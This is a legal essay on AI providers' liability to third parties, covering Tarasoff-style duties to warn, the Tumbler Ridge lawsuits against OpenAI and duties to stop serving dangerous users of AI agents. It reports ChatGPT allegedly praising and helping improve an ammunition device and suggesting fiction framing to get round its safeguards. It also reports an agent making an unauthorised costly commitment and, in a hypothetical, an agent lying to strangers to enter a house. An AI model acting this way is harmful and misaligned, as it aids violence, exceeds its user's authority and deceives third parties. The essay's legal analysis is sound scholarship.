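The Supreme Court has twice refused to hold a technology company liable for continuing to serve people it knew were breaking the law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies had aided the attack by letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas explained that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in wrongdoing. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and the family could not closely connect their services to the attack.

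*Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026) involved more specific notice. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers' connections to music piracy. Over about two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019, though an appeals court later threw out the amount. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to supply the connection while knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had unnecessarily closed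 off other grounds for liability.

If those rules governed Doe's suit, she would probably lose, because she does not claim that OpenAI wanted anyone to stalk her. But both cases concerned secondary liability, which makes a company answer for someone else's wrong almost as if it had joined in, so it makes sense to require intent. Negligence concerns the company's own carelessness, and entrustment has never required a supplier to want the harm. K-Mart did not want Knapp to shoot anyone, and his victim would have had no claim if knowledge without intent were never enough. Both decisions also interpret federal law, so California's courts remain free to develop their own law of negligence.

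OpenAI can still use *Taamneh* and *Cox* to argue about duty. Justice Thomas observed in *Taamneh* that the plaintiffs had identified no duty requiring communication companies to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service illicitly. A California judge deciding whether to create such a duty will have to deal with that passage and the practical worry behind it. Cox supplied internet service to whole households, so disconnecting one because a teenager had pirated songs would also have cut off his parents.

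This worry applies less to ChatGPT. Suspending an account usually affects one person, who keeps his internet connection and can still use other software. The notices sent to Cox identified a connection but not the person using it, whereas Doe gave OpenAI a name and an email address, and the company could read the chats. ChatGPT also wrote the reports, while a phone company only carries its customers' words. *Taamneh* would be a much better defense against a plaintiff who complained only that OpenAI knows some of its hundreds of millions of users are stalkers.

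## Whether a provider must warn others about a violent user

A provider that closes a stalker's account stops its chatbot from writing reports about his victim, but it has not warned her or the police that he is dangerous. In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, from ChatGPT after she described scenes of gun violence, but it did not tell the police. The following February she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the province are now suing OpenAI for failing to warn anyone. The leading precedent is a fifty-year-old California case about a therapist.

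### The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October.

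That is her parents' account, which the court assumed to be true when it decided whether they could sue. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Supreme Court of California, 1976), the majority held that they could. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else. The therapist's relationship with the patient is enough to create this duty, even if the therapist has no relationship with the victim. Justice Tobriner pointed out that courts already held doctors liable to people infected by a patient whose disease the doctor had carelessly failed to diagnose.

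Psychiatrists' organisations told the court that therapists who predict violence are wrong more often than they are right. Tobriner replied that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that the therapists in this case had predicted the killing. He considered some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. He also rejected an absolute rule of confidentiality, but he did not want therapists to report threats routinely, since patients carry out very few of them.

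The campus police fared better than the therapists because the court held that they had no special relationship with Tarasoff or Poddar, and so no duty to warn her. Moore had told them about Poddar, and they had taken him into custody, but knowing about a threat was not enough to create a duty. A plaintiff who relies on *Tarasoff* against an AI company has to show that the company's position was more like Moore's than like the officers'.

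### Identifiable victims, and how the states differ

The victim in such a case must be "readily identifiable", even if the patient never names her. The parents in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (Supreme Court of California, 1980) could not meet this requirement. The county had sent a young offender home on leave, allegedly knowing that he had said he would kill a small child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The court held by five votes to two, with Tobriner dissenting, that the county had no duty to warn the local parents, the offender's mother or the police, because he had not threatened a particular child. The majority relied partly on the legislature's decision to accept the risks of releasing offenders, a reason that would not help a private company.

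California put the therapist's duty into a statute in 1985. According to Lior, the law professor who has proposed a similar duty for AI companies, therapists there now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. In 2004 a California appeals court extended the duty to threats that a therapist hears about from someone other than the patient. If a court applied this rule to chatbots, a report like Jane Doe's could trigger a provider's duty, as could the user's own words.

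Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that have no rule. In the permissive states, a therapist who warns is protected from a claim for breach of confidence. Other counts differ, partly because courts in states such as Alabama and Georgia have said they would recognise a duty in the right case (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014, *The Tarasoff Rule*). Most states that impose a duty require an identifiable victim, and most require imminent danger. Commentators have interpreted "imminent" as anything from a few days to several months.

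Washington's highest court went much further in a 2016 case, which Justia's *Volk v. DeMeerleer (Majority and Dissent)* summarises. Jan DeMeerleer had talked about suicidal and homicidal thoughts during nine years of psychiatric treatment but had never named his former girlfriend or her children as possible victims. He killed her and one of her sons, then himself. The court held that the psychiatrist could still have owed the victims a duty. Schlicher, a doctor and lawyer who criticised the ruling, reported that 41 of the 44 jurisdictions with cases on this question had kept the duty narrower.

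People harmed by patients have seldom won lawsuits against clinicians. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found six verdicts for plaintiffs in 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006, although this count omits cases that were settled or never appealed. Statutes that required a warning seemed to protect clinicians best. Of the 17 cases that appeals courts sent back for further proceedings, seven came from jurisdictions that permitted a warning but did not require it. When a statute leaves the decision to clinicians, they may have to defend it to a jury instead of just showing that they followed a definite instruction.

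### Refusing service without warning anyone

A provider can close an account and tell nobody, as OpenAI did in June 2025. It can also call the police and leave the account open, perhaps because detectives do not want to alert the user. A ban takes away a tool the user may need for an attack, while a warning lets the intended victim stay somewhere else for a while or lets the police find out whether the user has a gun. Someone who already has a gun and a plan may no longer need a chatbot, and once the provider bans him, it can no longer see what he is planning.

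A mistaken police report can also do more harm than a mistaken ban. A novelist who loses her account can complain and get it back, but a report may bring armed officers to her door. A provider should therefore have stronger evidence before it calls the police than before it suspends an account, so a ban does not prove that the provider had enough evidence to call the police. OpenAI can fairly make this argument about its ban of Van Rootselaar, though it would have to explain what further evidence it was waiting for.

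### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five pupils and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's chats eight months before the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. British Columbia alleges that they recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province's lawyers wrote, as quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). Their evidence that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street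 Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Lior reports that OpenAI said the chats did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Altman later told the town in a letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but he did not concede in the apology that the law required it to.

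By September the number of claims had reached 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Aiding and abetting is much harder to prove than negligence. On 21 September, British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco, seeking damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence.

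The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. OpenAI's own defence suggests that she used it for months. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says she complained about updates it made in autumn 2025, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. To complain about those updates, she must still have been a user well after June. Whether OpenAI was careless to let her back in depends on how easily it could have recognised her, for example by her phone number or device. In Doe's case it agreed to take some steps against new accounts, so it can evidently do something about returning users. But even a perfect ban would not have stopped her from moving to a competitor.

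The parties also disagree about what ChatGPT told her. CP24 recounts two articles in *Mother Jones*, at least one of which relied on unnamed sources. They reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it. It also reportedly suggested that she get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

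Both accounts could be true. The number of refusals doesn't show what ChatGPT said when it did answer, and it may include many requests unrelated to violence. The refusals could also hurt OpenAI on the question of notice, since a bar that proved it had refused a customer 1,800 times would also prove it had ample opportunity to learn what he was like.

The chats should settle some of this. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to let OpenAI keep them entirely secret, and ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints and most of their supporting papers publicly five days later. She allowed redactions of instructions for making weapons and of references to third parties, and put off deciding about the complete logs until further argument. She said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health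 issues".

### Did OpenAI owe the victims a warning?

In a motion that Bot Mutiny described on 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it has no duty like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. No judge in these cases had ruled on the question by that date.

The point about therapists is the weaker of the argument's two parts. OpenAI did not diagnose or treat Van Rootselaar, and it can compare itself to the campus police, who knew about Poddar but owed Tarasoff no duty. But the police had held Poddar only briefly, whereas OpenAI had a continuing relationship with a user who confided in its product, and it could end her access at any time. A court could reasonably find that enough for a special relationship, though that would extend *Tarasoff* well beyond the professions to which courts have applied it.

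The lack of an identifiable victim is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, unless the chats pointed to the school or to her family. They can argue that a victim's identity matters less when the warning goes to the police, who only need to know which user to visit. That argument is good in principle, but the parents in *Thompson* lost even though they also complained that nobody had told the police.

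The plaintiffs would do better to argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. California requires a special relationship only when the defendant did not create the risk. In *Brown*, for example, the Olympic committee had not created it. If ChatGPT did help Van Rootselaar improve an ammunition device, OpenAI would owe an ordinary duty of care, and its silence in June 2025 would be one of several ways it might have breached that duty. What ChatGPT told her may therefore matter more than OpenAI's internal disagreement about calling the RCMP.

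The plaintiffs must also prove that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. In *Tarasoff* the therapist called the police, who met Poddar and let him go. The RCMP might likewise have visited the teenager, found her polite, and left. The claim is stronger if her chats would have given officers grounds to look for guns.

OpenAI has also tried to move the dispute to Canada. In September it filed dozens of motions arguing that British Columbia's courts should hear the cases because they involve the province's policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the United States is where OpenAI decided not to report. A Canadian judge would probably begin with *Childs*, which limits duties to intervene but recognises them for businesses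 that serve the public. OpenAI fits that description better than the private party hosts in *Childs* did, though a chatbot is very different from a bar.

### Florida State University and Suzanne Adams

OpenAI makes a different factual argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If no one at OpenAI had looked at his chats, the widow would have to show that someone should have. Justice Mosk agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. He would have rejected a claim of that kind, but the majority's rule could allow it.

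In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut, and then killed himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was part of a plot against him. Adams never used ChatGPT, so she could not have read its warnings or stopped using it, and was as much an outsider as the cyclist hit by a bar's customer. She was also easy to identify. But a man who tells a chatbot that his mother is spying on him has not threatened to kill her, so a duty to warn that depends on threats might never have arisen. Soelberg's estate is also suing, partly over harm to Soelberg himself, which is not a third-party claim.

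### Lior's narrow duty

Lior wants courts to recognise a duty to protect or warn, limited to conversations that a company's automated systems have flagged. The Tumbler Ridge case is relatively straightforward on this view, because the system flagged the chats and people then reviewed them. The proposal relies on negligence, which is a practical advantage because a court could ask whether the company responded sensibly to what it had seen without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or why a model produced a particular answer.

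Lior concedes that even trained therapists predict violence badly, and that a company's reviewers may have no relevant expertise. Mosk asked in 1976 which professional standards a court should apply, and that question is harder to answer for people who read chats for a technology company. Without agreed standards, a jury that knows about the shooting will be tempted to see every earlier sign as obvious.

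One response is to hold a company liable only if its reviewers concluded that a user was seriously dangerous. The families' allegation about the overruled staff would satisfy that test. But the test would give companies a reason to discourage reviewers from writing down their conclusions. It would be better to base liability on whether a reasonable reviewer would have concluded from the flagged chats that the user was seriously dangerous.

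Lior also accepts that when a user names no victim, it may be unclear to whom the company owes the duty. The obvious answer is to notify the police, since the company usually knows more about the user than about anyone he might attack. False alarms are a harder problem. Tobriner called them a "reasonable price" when he was considering therapists, who have a limited number of patients. A service with hundreds of millions of users, few of them dangerous, would raise far more false alarms.

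Users might also name an emergency contact, an idea Lior raises mainly for people at risk of suicide. Telling a relative is gentler than sending the police. In the cases described above, Van Rootselaar and Soelberg both killed their mothers, and each mother might well have been the named contact. A message to her would have warned the victim, although it might also have started a quarrel.

Therapists who discussed a warning with the patient before giving it reported that it helped their relationship or made no difference, according to Johnson and colleagues, while unannounced warnings damaged the relationship. A provider could similarly ask a user whether he means what he wrote and explain what will happen if he does. It should not do so if he seems ready to act, because he might attack sooner.

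### When companies call the police

OpenAI's 2025 threshold depended on whether the risk was immediate, which suits a man who is loading a gun but not someone who will attack eight months later. Johnson and colleagues describe advice that therapists focus less on timing and more on whether the patient could carry out the threat, for instance because he has been violent before. A provider can rarely check whether a user could carry out a threat, but the police often can, which is a reason to tell them earlier.

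OpenAI reported users in 2026, including the Florida man who planned to kill his former girlfriend. He had identified his victim, a place and a deadline, so almost any rule would have covered him, and his case does not show whether the company has lowered its threshold for reporting. The company's count of referrals for the third quarter does not show this either, because it came without a baseline.

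None of the claims described in the Tumbler Ridge coverage relies on a statute that requires chatbot companies to call the police. The state laws that followed *Tarasoff* apply to mental health professionals. Privacy law mostly deals with whether a company may disclose users' information. The US Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' messages but has an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Canada's federal privacy law also has an emergency exception. OpenAI was therefore in much the same position as a therapist in a state that permits warnings without requiring them.

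British Columbia is asking a judge to change that for one company, but a legislature could change it for all of them. It could also set the threshold for reporting, decide which police force receives a report from abroad, and protect companies that report in good faith. Companies might prefer such a law to the current uncertainty, because therapists have done much better under statutes that tell them when to warn.

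## A duty not to serve, applied to providers of AI agents

A provider that has read a user's threats can warn the police. It can also stop serving the user, as a bar can refuse a customer another drink. Refusal is more complicated with an AI agent because the agent may be halfway through a job when the provider learns that something is wrong.

### How an agent differs from a drink or a chat

An AI agent can carry out a user's request itself, on systems that belong to other people. It can send emails, pay for goods and hire a stranger to knock on a door. A bartender only serves the drink, and a chatbot only explains how to find an address, so the customer or user still has to act. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes personal agents that run on a schedule, keep a memory of earlier sessions and send messages for their users on services such as WhatsApp and Slack.

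An AI agent can keep working after its user's condition changes. A man may connect it to his email and bank card while he is well, and six weeks later, when he is manic, it still has the same permissions. In most states, a bar's liability depends on whether the customer looked drunk when it served him. An agent has no single moment of service, so a comparable rule would have to treat each new task as a separate act of service.

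The agent may also do something nobody asked for. Yao recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

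A provider can usually stop an agent after supplying it, unlike a bartender whose customer has already drunk the whisky. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious use, limit what a user can do and cut off the user's access. It can do this remotely, whereas a tool-hire shop would have to collect a chainsaw in person.

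### Three types of interaction

Yao proposes that courts decide who is liable by comparing the user's plan with what the AI system did. In "pure tool use", a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine, and ordinary product liability applies. In "collaborative planning", the person and the system divide the work. The user may set a goal and let the agent choose how to reach it, as in Davos, or the system may recommend something that the user carries out, as when a lawyer files a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented. In "autonomous drift", the agent pursues a goal that the user never set.

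Yao matches each type with an existing rule. A client who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the methods the contractor chooses. By analogy, Heyneman should not automatically be liable for the sponsorship, and the company that let the agent make such commitments without asking him may be. A lawyer who relies on a system's research has to check it, but liability shifts towards the developer if the system presented guesses as established facts. Drift resembles a "frolic", in which an employee abandons his work for his own purposes and his employer stops being liable for him. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

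To classify a case, a court would look at the harmful step in the agent's log and check whether a chain of subgoals or actions connects it to a goal the user set. The court would also check whether the step fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation. The Davos sponsorship was unauthorised, but it counts as collaboration rather than drift because it was a means to Heyneman's goal.

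Logs and confirmation requests work well when the user is harmless and the agent goes wrong, but they help much less when the agent does exactly what a dangerous user wants. If a stalker tells an agent to find his former girlfriend's address, the log will show that the agent followed instructions, and the stalker will confirm the request if asked.

### Misuse and foreseeability

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should govern most misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into someone's crypto wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though it only released a good tutor. A developer collects only part of a general-purpose model's benefit to society, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back useful features. It might, for instance, make the model refuse too many innocent questions about safe doses of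 a common medicine. Under negligence, the developer is liable only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified.

Some people in the industry think developers should not be liable for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. Ramakrishnan's article lists "careless entrustments of highly dangerous (but nondefective) models" among the harms that negligence law can cover. It also quotes the Third Restatement's warning that judges should be cautious about letting juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a driving licence. That caution protects a provider that knows nothing about a user, but gives little protection to one that has complaints about him on file.

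*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) proposes that judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent. (A misaligned agent behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended.) In some states, including New York, judges examine the particular facts before deciding whether the defendant owed a duty, so a developer could have a claim dismissed at that stage by arguing that nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events. Under the proposal, the jury would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury.

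The justification is that developers chose the unpredictability. They prefer complex models whose reasoning nobody can follow because those models perform better, and they let agents act unsupervised because that makes them useful. This is a good reason not to excuse a developer when its agent malfunctions, but a weaker one in cases of misuse, since a stalker's intentions do not depend on how opaque the model is. What the provider knew about the stalker is a better basis for a duty in those cases.

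Abungu's proposal is limited to personal injury, so it would not help someone whose savings an agent emptied. Negligence law already offers little remedy for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan would widen the duty to cover such harm when an agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as fraud.

### One user, followed from sign-up to injury

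In a hypothetical case, Leo, a self-employed joiner, connects an agent to his email and bank card so it can pay suppliers and answer customers. No dram shop law covers software, so the case illustrates how similar rules for agents would work.

In March Leo becomes manic. He sleeps two hours a night and has decided that Nina, his former business partner, stole his designs. But his messages to the agent are still brief instructions about invoices. If he used the agent to hurt Nina now, she would have no entrustment claim, because the provider had no reason to think he was dangerous. She would also have no claim under a rule like those in Texas or New York, because there were no signs for the provider to notice.

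Under the Illinois statute, a seller can be liable regardless of what it noticed, but only if its alcohol made the customer drunk. The agent did not make Leo manic. (A plaintiff who says that a chatbot fed the user's delusions, as Jane Doe does, could draw a closer comparison.) A legislature could write a broader version that made providers pay whenever an impaired user did harm with their agent. Nina would then recover up to the cap. Under strict liability for misuse, she would recover all her losses from a company that could not have known that Leo was manic. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is most persuasive in such a case.

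**Repeated flags.** Over nine days in April, the provider's software flags Leo's account six times. Four flags concern his belief that he will rebuild the city and an order for $60,000 of timber. The other two concern messages in which he writes that Nina will "pay for it" and asks the agent for her new address. The first four mainly show a danger to Leo's finances, so they add little to a claim by Nina. The two about her could support an entrustment claim, because that rule covers what a supplier should have known, and a jury could find that somebody should have read them.

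Nina might also succeed under a New York-style rule, if the court treated an automated flag like a sign of intoxication that a bartender saw. She would probably fail under a Texas-style rule, which would require an obvious and clear danger. Strict liability would give the same result as before.

**A victim's report.** On 10 April Nina writes to the provider. She gives Leo's name and email address, attaches forty hostile emails that the agent sent from his account, and says that he is ill and she is afraid of him. The provider can check her attachments against its log in a few minutes. If they match, letting the agent carry out any further task for Leo looks like lending a chainsaw to someone who is already handling one dangerously. Nina's entrustment claim is now strong, and she may even be able to meet the Texas-style test.

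Four days later, the provider has done nothing. Leo types, "Get my designs out of her house today, whatever it takes," and finally falls asleep. The agent books two removal men and tells them in writing that Leo owns the house. They force the door, and in the confusion Nina falls down the stairs and breaks her hip. Her losses total $300,000.

Nina can argue that the provider knew about Leo and that sending strangers to her house is the sort of thing she had warned it about. The agent did the work while Leo was asleep, so she can also show causation more easily than Doe, whose stalker could leave threatening voicemails without any AI. The provider will reply that Leo could have phoned the removal men himself, though in his state he might have struggled to give them a plausible story.

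A Texas- or New York-style rule would now probably let her recover in full, unless the provider had a safe harbour. The looser Illinois-style rule would let her recover in any case, but its current cap of $90,411.55 is less than a third of her losses.

Nina has another claim that does not depend on Leo's condition. The agent lied about who owned the house, though nobody told it to. Under Yao's scheme this is still collaboration, because the lie was a means to Leo's goal, and the provider may then be liable because its agent did not get confirmation before taking a risky step that affected a third party. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself, because it closely resembles a human wrong. Under strict product liability, Nina would argue that an agent that deceives strangers to get into a house is defectively designed.

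### Who should owe the duty

The duty should fall on whoever has information about the user and can stop the agent. In Leo's case, that is the provider. If he had instead bought his agent from a deployer, such as a bookkeeping firm that sells it under its own name, Nina would probably complain to the firm. The firm should then act on her report, and pass it on if only the provider can stop the agent.

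In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer supplies a model to a university, which carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The developer should not have to pay unless it had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. By the same reasoning, a provider should not be liable for every mistake a deployer makes, but it should act once it learns that a deployer throws away letters like Nina's.

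A flatmate who lets Leo use her account is much more like a private host than a bar. She makes no money from his use and has no staff to review it, so a duty to monitor him would be excessive. But if she knows that he is using the agent to threaten Nina and gives him the new password anyway, she is in the same position as Owen, who handed his car keys to a drunk friend.

A duty not to serve is hardest to apply to publishers of open weights, who post the numbers that make up a trained model online, where anyone can download and run it. Ramakrishnan explains that a publisher cannot then monitor users, correct the model or withdraw it, and that someone with modest technical skill can remove its safeguards. The publisher therefore could not comply with a duty to stop serving Leo. It can still owe a duty of care when it decides whether to release the model, which means weighing the risk of misuse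 against benefits such as independent safety research. A company that runs an open model for paying customers on its own computers should have the same duty as any other provider. But if Leo runs one at home, no company can stop him, so a duty not to serve cannot protect Nina.

### What should trigger the duty, and what it should require

The duty should arise when a provider has reason to believe that a particular user is likely to injure someone else. Neither a diagnosis nor the timber order should be enough. A considerate provider might offer Leo a spending limit, but for his own sake, not because of a duty to third parties. The provider should be treated as knowing what a reasonable review of the flags and letters it already holds would have revealed, but it should not have to investigate a user's life outside the service.

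What the provider has to do should depend on how good its evidence is:

| What the provider has | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One ambiguous flag | Require confirmation before the agent pays or contacts anyone new |
| Repeated flags about the same person | Have an employee read the log; stop the agent from looking up or contacting that person |
| A report that the log supports | Pause everything the agent does that affects other people, including scheduled tasks |
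| A serious threat, or an attempt to get round the pause | Suspend the account, block new ones and consider a warning |

Asking the user to confirm an action is a standard safeguard against an agent's mistakes. Yao would require it before any high-risk action, while accepting that users may get into the habit of clicking yes. Confirmation works poorly with manic users, who will approve almost anything. It would be better for the agent to wait a day before making a large payment or writing to a stranger, or to ask for approval from someone Leo chose while he was well.

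Stopping an agent can also do harm, which is rarely true of refusing someone a drink. Leo's agent may order his medication or pay his assistant's wages. The provider should therefore stop the dangerous tasks first and give him a list of any tasks left unfinished.

The user should also have a right to appeal. The provider should explain why it paused the agent, without revealing Nina's report if that might put her in danger. Whoever hears the appeal should read the whole log, because one mistaken flag does not prove that the user is safe.

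All this depends on good records, and the company most likely to be sued controls them. Yao would require logs that no one can secretly alter, covering the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. If logs are missing or suspiciously selective, courts could assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company prove that it was careful. Without that rule, a provider could defeat claims like Nina's by routinely deleting its logs.

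A safe harbour would give careful companies some certainty, but Texas is a poor model because its rule rewards employers for sending staff on a course. An equivalent rule for AI would protect any provider that published a safety policy. A better rule would protect a provider that answers victims' reports within, say, 48 hours, has employees review repeated flags, keeps proper logs and lets an outside auditor check that it does these things. A provider that read Nina's letter, confirmed it and did nothing should lose the protection.

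A cap on damages would also be hard to justify. Illinois capped awards against bars because victims there do not have to prove carelessness. Nina would have to prove that the provider had notice and did too little, so she should get full compensation if she succeeds. A cap would make more sense under strict liability.

### Why the provider should pay, and how much care is reasonable

Leo is the obvious person to sue, but he has spent his savings on timber, so without a claim against the provider Nina would bear most of the loss herself. The ability to pay does not by itself justify making a company liable, because that reasoning would also cover companies that had nothing to do with the harm. The provider is different because it supplied the means of the harm, earned money from it and could have stopped the agent at little expense after 10 April.

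Courts have a rough test for how much care is reasonable. Abungu lists the things juries consider: how likely the harm was, how severe it might have been and what precautions were available. One of the cases the article cites is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss, or B < P × L. Few precautions prevent every injury, so it helps to add the share of injuries that the precaution would prevent, *s*:

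B < P × L × s

The table applies this to users in Leo's position at each stage. All the figures are invented. The loss is $300,000, each precaution prevents half the injuries, and a reviewer costs $45 an hour.

| What the provider knows | Chance of serious injury in the next month | P × L | P × L × s | Precaution and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1 in 10 million | $0.03 | $0.015 | One-minute check by an employee: $0.75 |
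| Repeated flags | 1 in 10,000 | $30 | $15 | 15-minute review: $11.25 |
| Repeated flags | 1 in 10,000 | $30 | $15 | One-month suspension: $400 |
| Flags and a report that the log supports | 1 in 100 | $3,000 | $1,500 | One-month suspension: $400 |

On these figures, the provider need not have employees check ordinary users. After repeated flags, it should pay for a review, but it should not suspend every flagged user, because the lost work would cost far more than the injuries prevented. After a report like Nina's, it should suspend the account. The user, not the provider, bears most of the $400 loss. A court should still count it, since otherwise suspending people freely would be the company's cheapest option.

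The result for repeated flags is sensitive to the assumed chance of injury. If that chance were 1 in 20,000, the review would save only $7.50, less than it costs. Providers have not published the figures needed to estimate the chance. The result for a confirmed report is much more robust, because suspension would still be worthwhile if it prevented only 14% of the injuries.

### Objections and replies

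A duty like this could shut people with mental illnesses out of a technology that many of them need for work. Most people in a manic episode never injure anyone, but a company worried about liability might drop every user who mentioned lithium. This serious problem is the main reason to base the duty on evidence of danger to someone else. Similarly, the Americans with Disabilities Act lets a business exclude a customer who poses a direct threat to others, but only after assessing that person individually. Courts disagree about whether the act covers purely online services, so a law creating the new duty should itself ban companies from excluding users because of a diagnosis, and let users excluded for that reason claim damages.

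False alarms would be common because so few users are dangerous. Matching the response to the strength of the evidence would reduce but not eliminate the harm they cause. A harmless user might have to confirm a payment or wait a day to email a stranger, which is annoying but tolerable. Companies might instead skip the review and suspend users immediately because that is simpler. They will do this less often if wrongly suspended users can appeal quickly and, if they lose business, bring a claim against the company.

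Leo might move to another provider, but that takes more effort than walking to the next bar. He would have to reconnect his email and bank card and explain his grievances again, and a delay of a few days can matter in a manic episode. If switching were easy, refusing him would achieve little, and the first provider could argue that its failure to act made no difference. It would be unwise for providers to warn one another about dangerous users, as some casinos do about cheats, because a mistaken warning could lock someone out of every major service at once. It would be safer for a court to order a named person to stop using agents to contact the victim, with a hearing at which he could object.

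The alternative to this approach is no-fault liability, under which victims receive compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Nina would not need the provider's logs or an expert on mania to be compensated. A provider that had to pay regardless of fault would also lose its incentive to avoid looking for dangerous users. The money could come from the provider or from a fund. If 50 million people subscribed to agents and 1,000 third parties a year suffered injuries like Nina's, an annual levy of $6 per subscriber would cover the $300 million cost. Yao accepts that mandatory insurance or no-fault funds would work better than lawsuits when the liable party cannot pay.

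One difficulty with a fund for AI injuries is deciding which injuries it should cover. If an agent books a van for an ordinary house move and the driver hits a cyclist, the agent helped to bring about the accident, but it is hard to see why the fund should pay. Ramakrishnan thinks a government compensation scheme might be justified if AI causes great economic upheaval, but doubts that it should cover only injuries caused by AI. A flat levy also doesn't reward the provider that would have answered Nina's letter.

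It may be best to apply different liability rules to what users do and what agents do unasked. A provider should be liable for a dangerous user only if it had notice of the danger, because otherwise it would have to treat every customer as a suspect. When the agent deceives two removal men on its own initiative, the provider is better placed than anyone else to prevent this, so something close to no-fault liability is reasonable.

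### What legislators have done so far

The main American measures concern the design of AI systems, catastrophic risks or the defences companies may raise. None creates a duty that depends on what a provider knows about an individual user.

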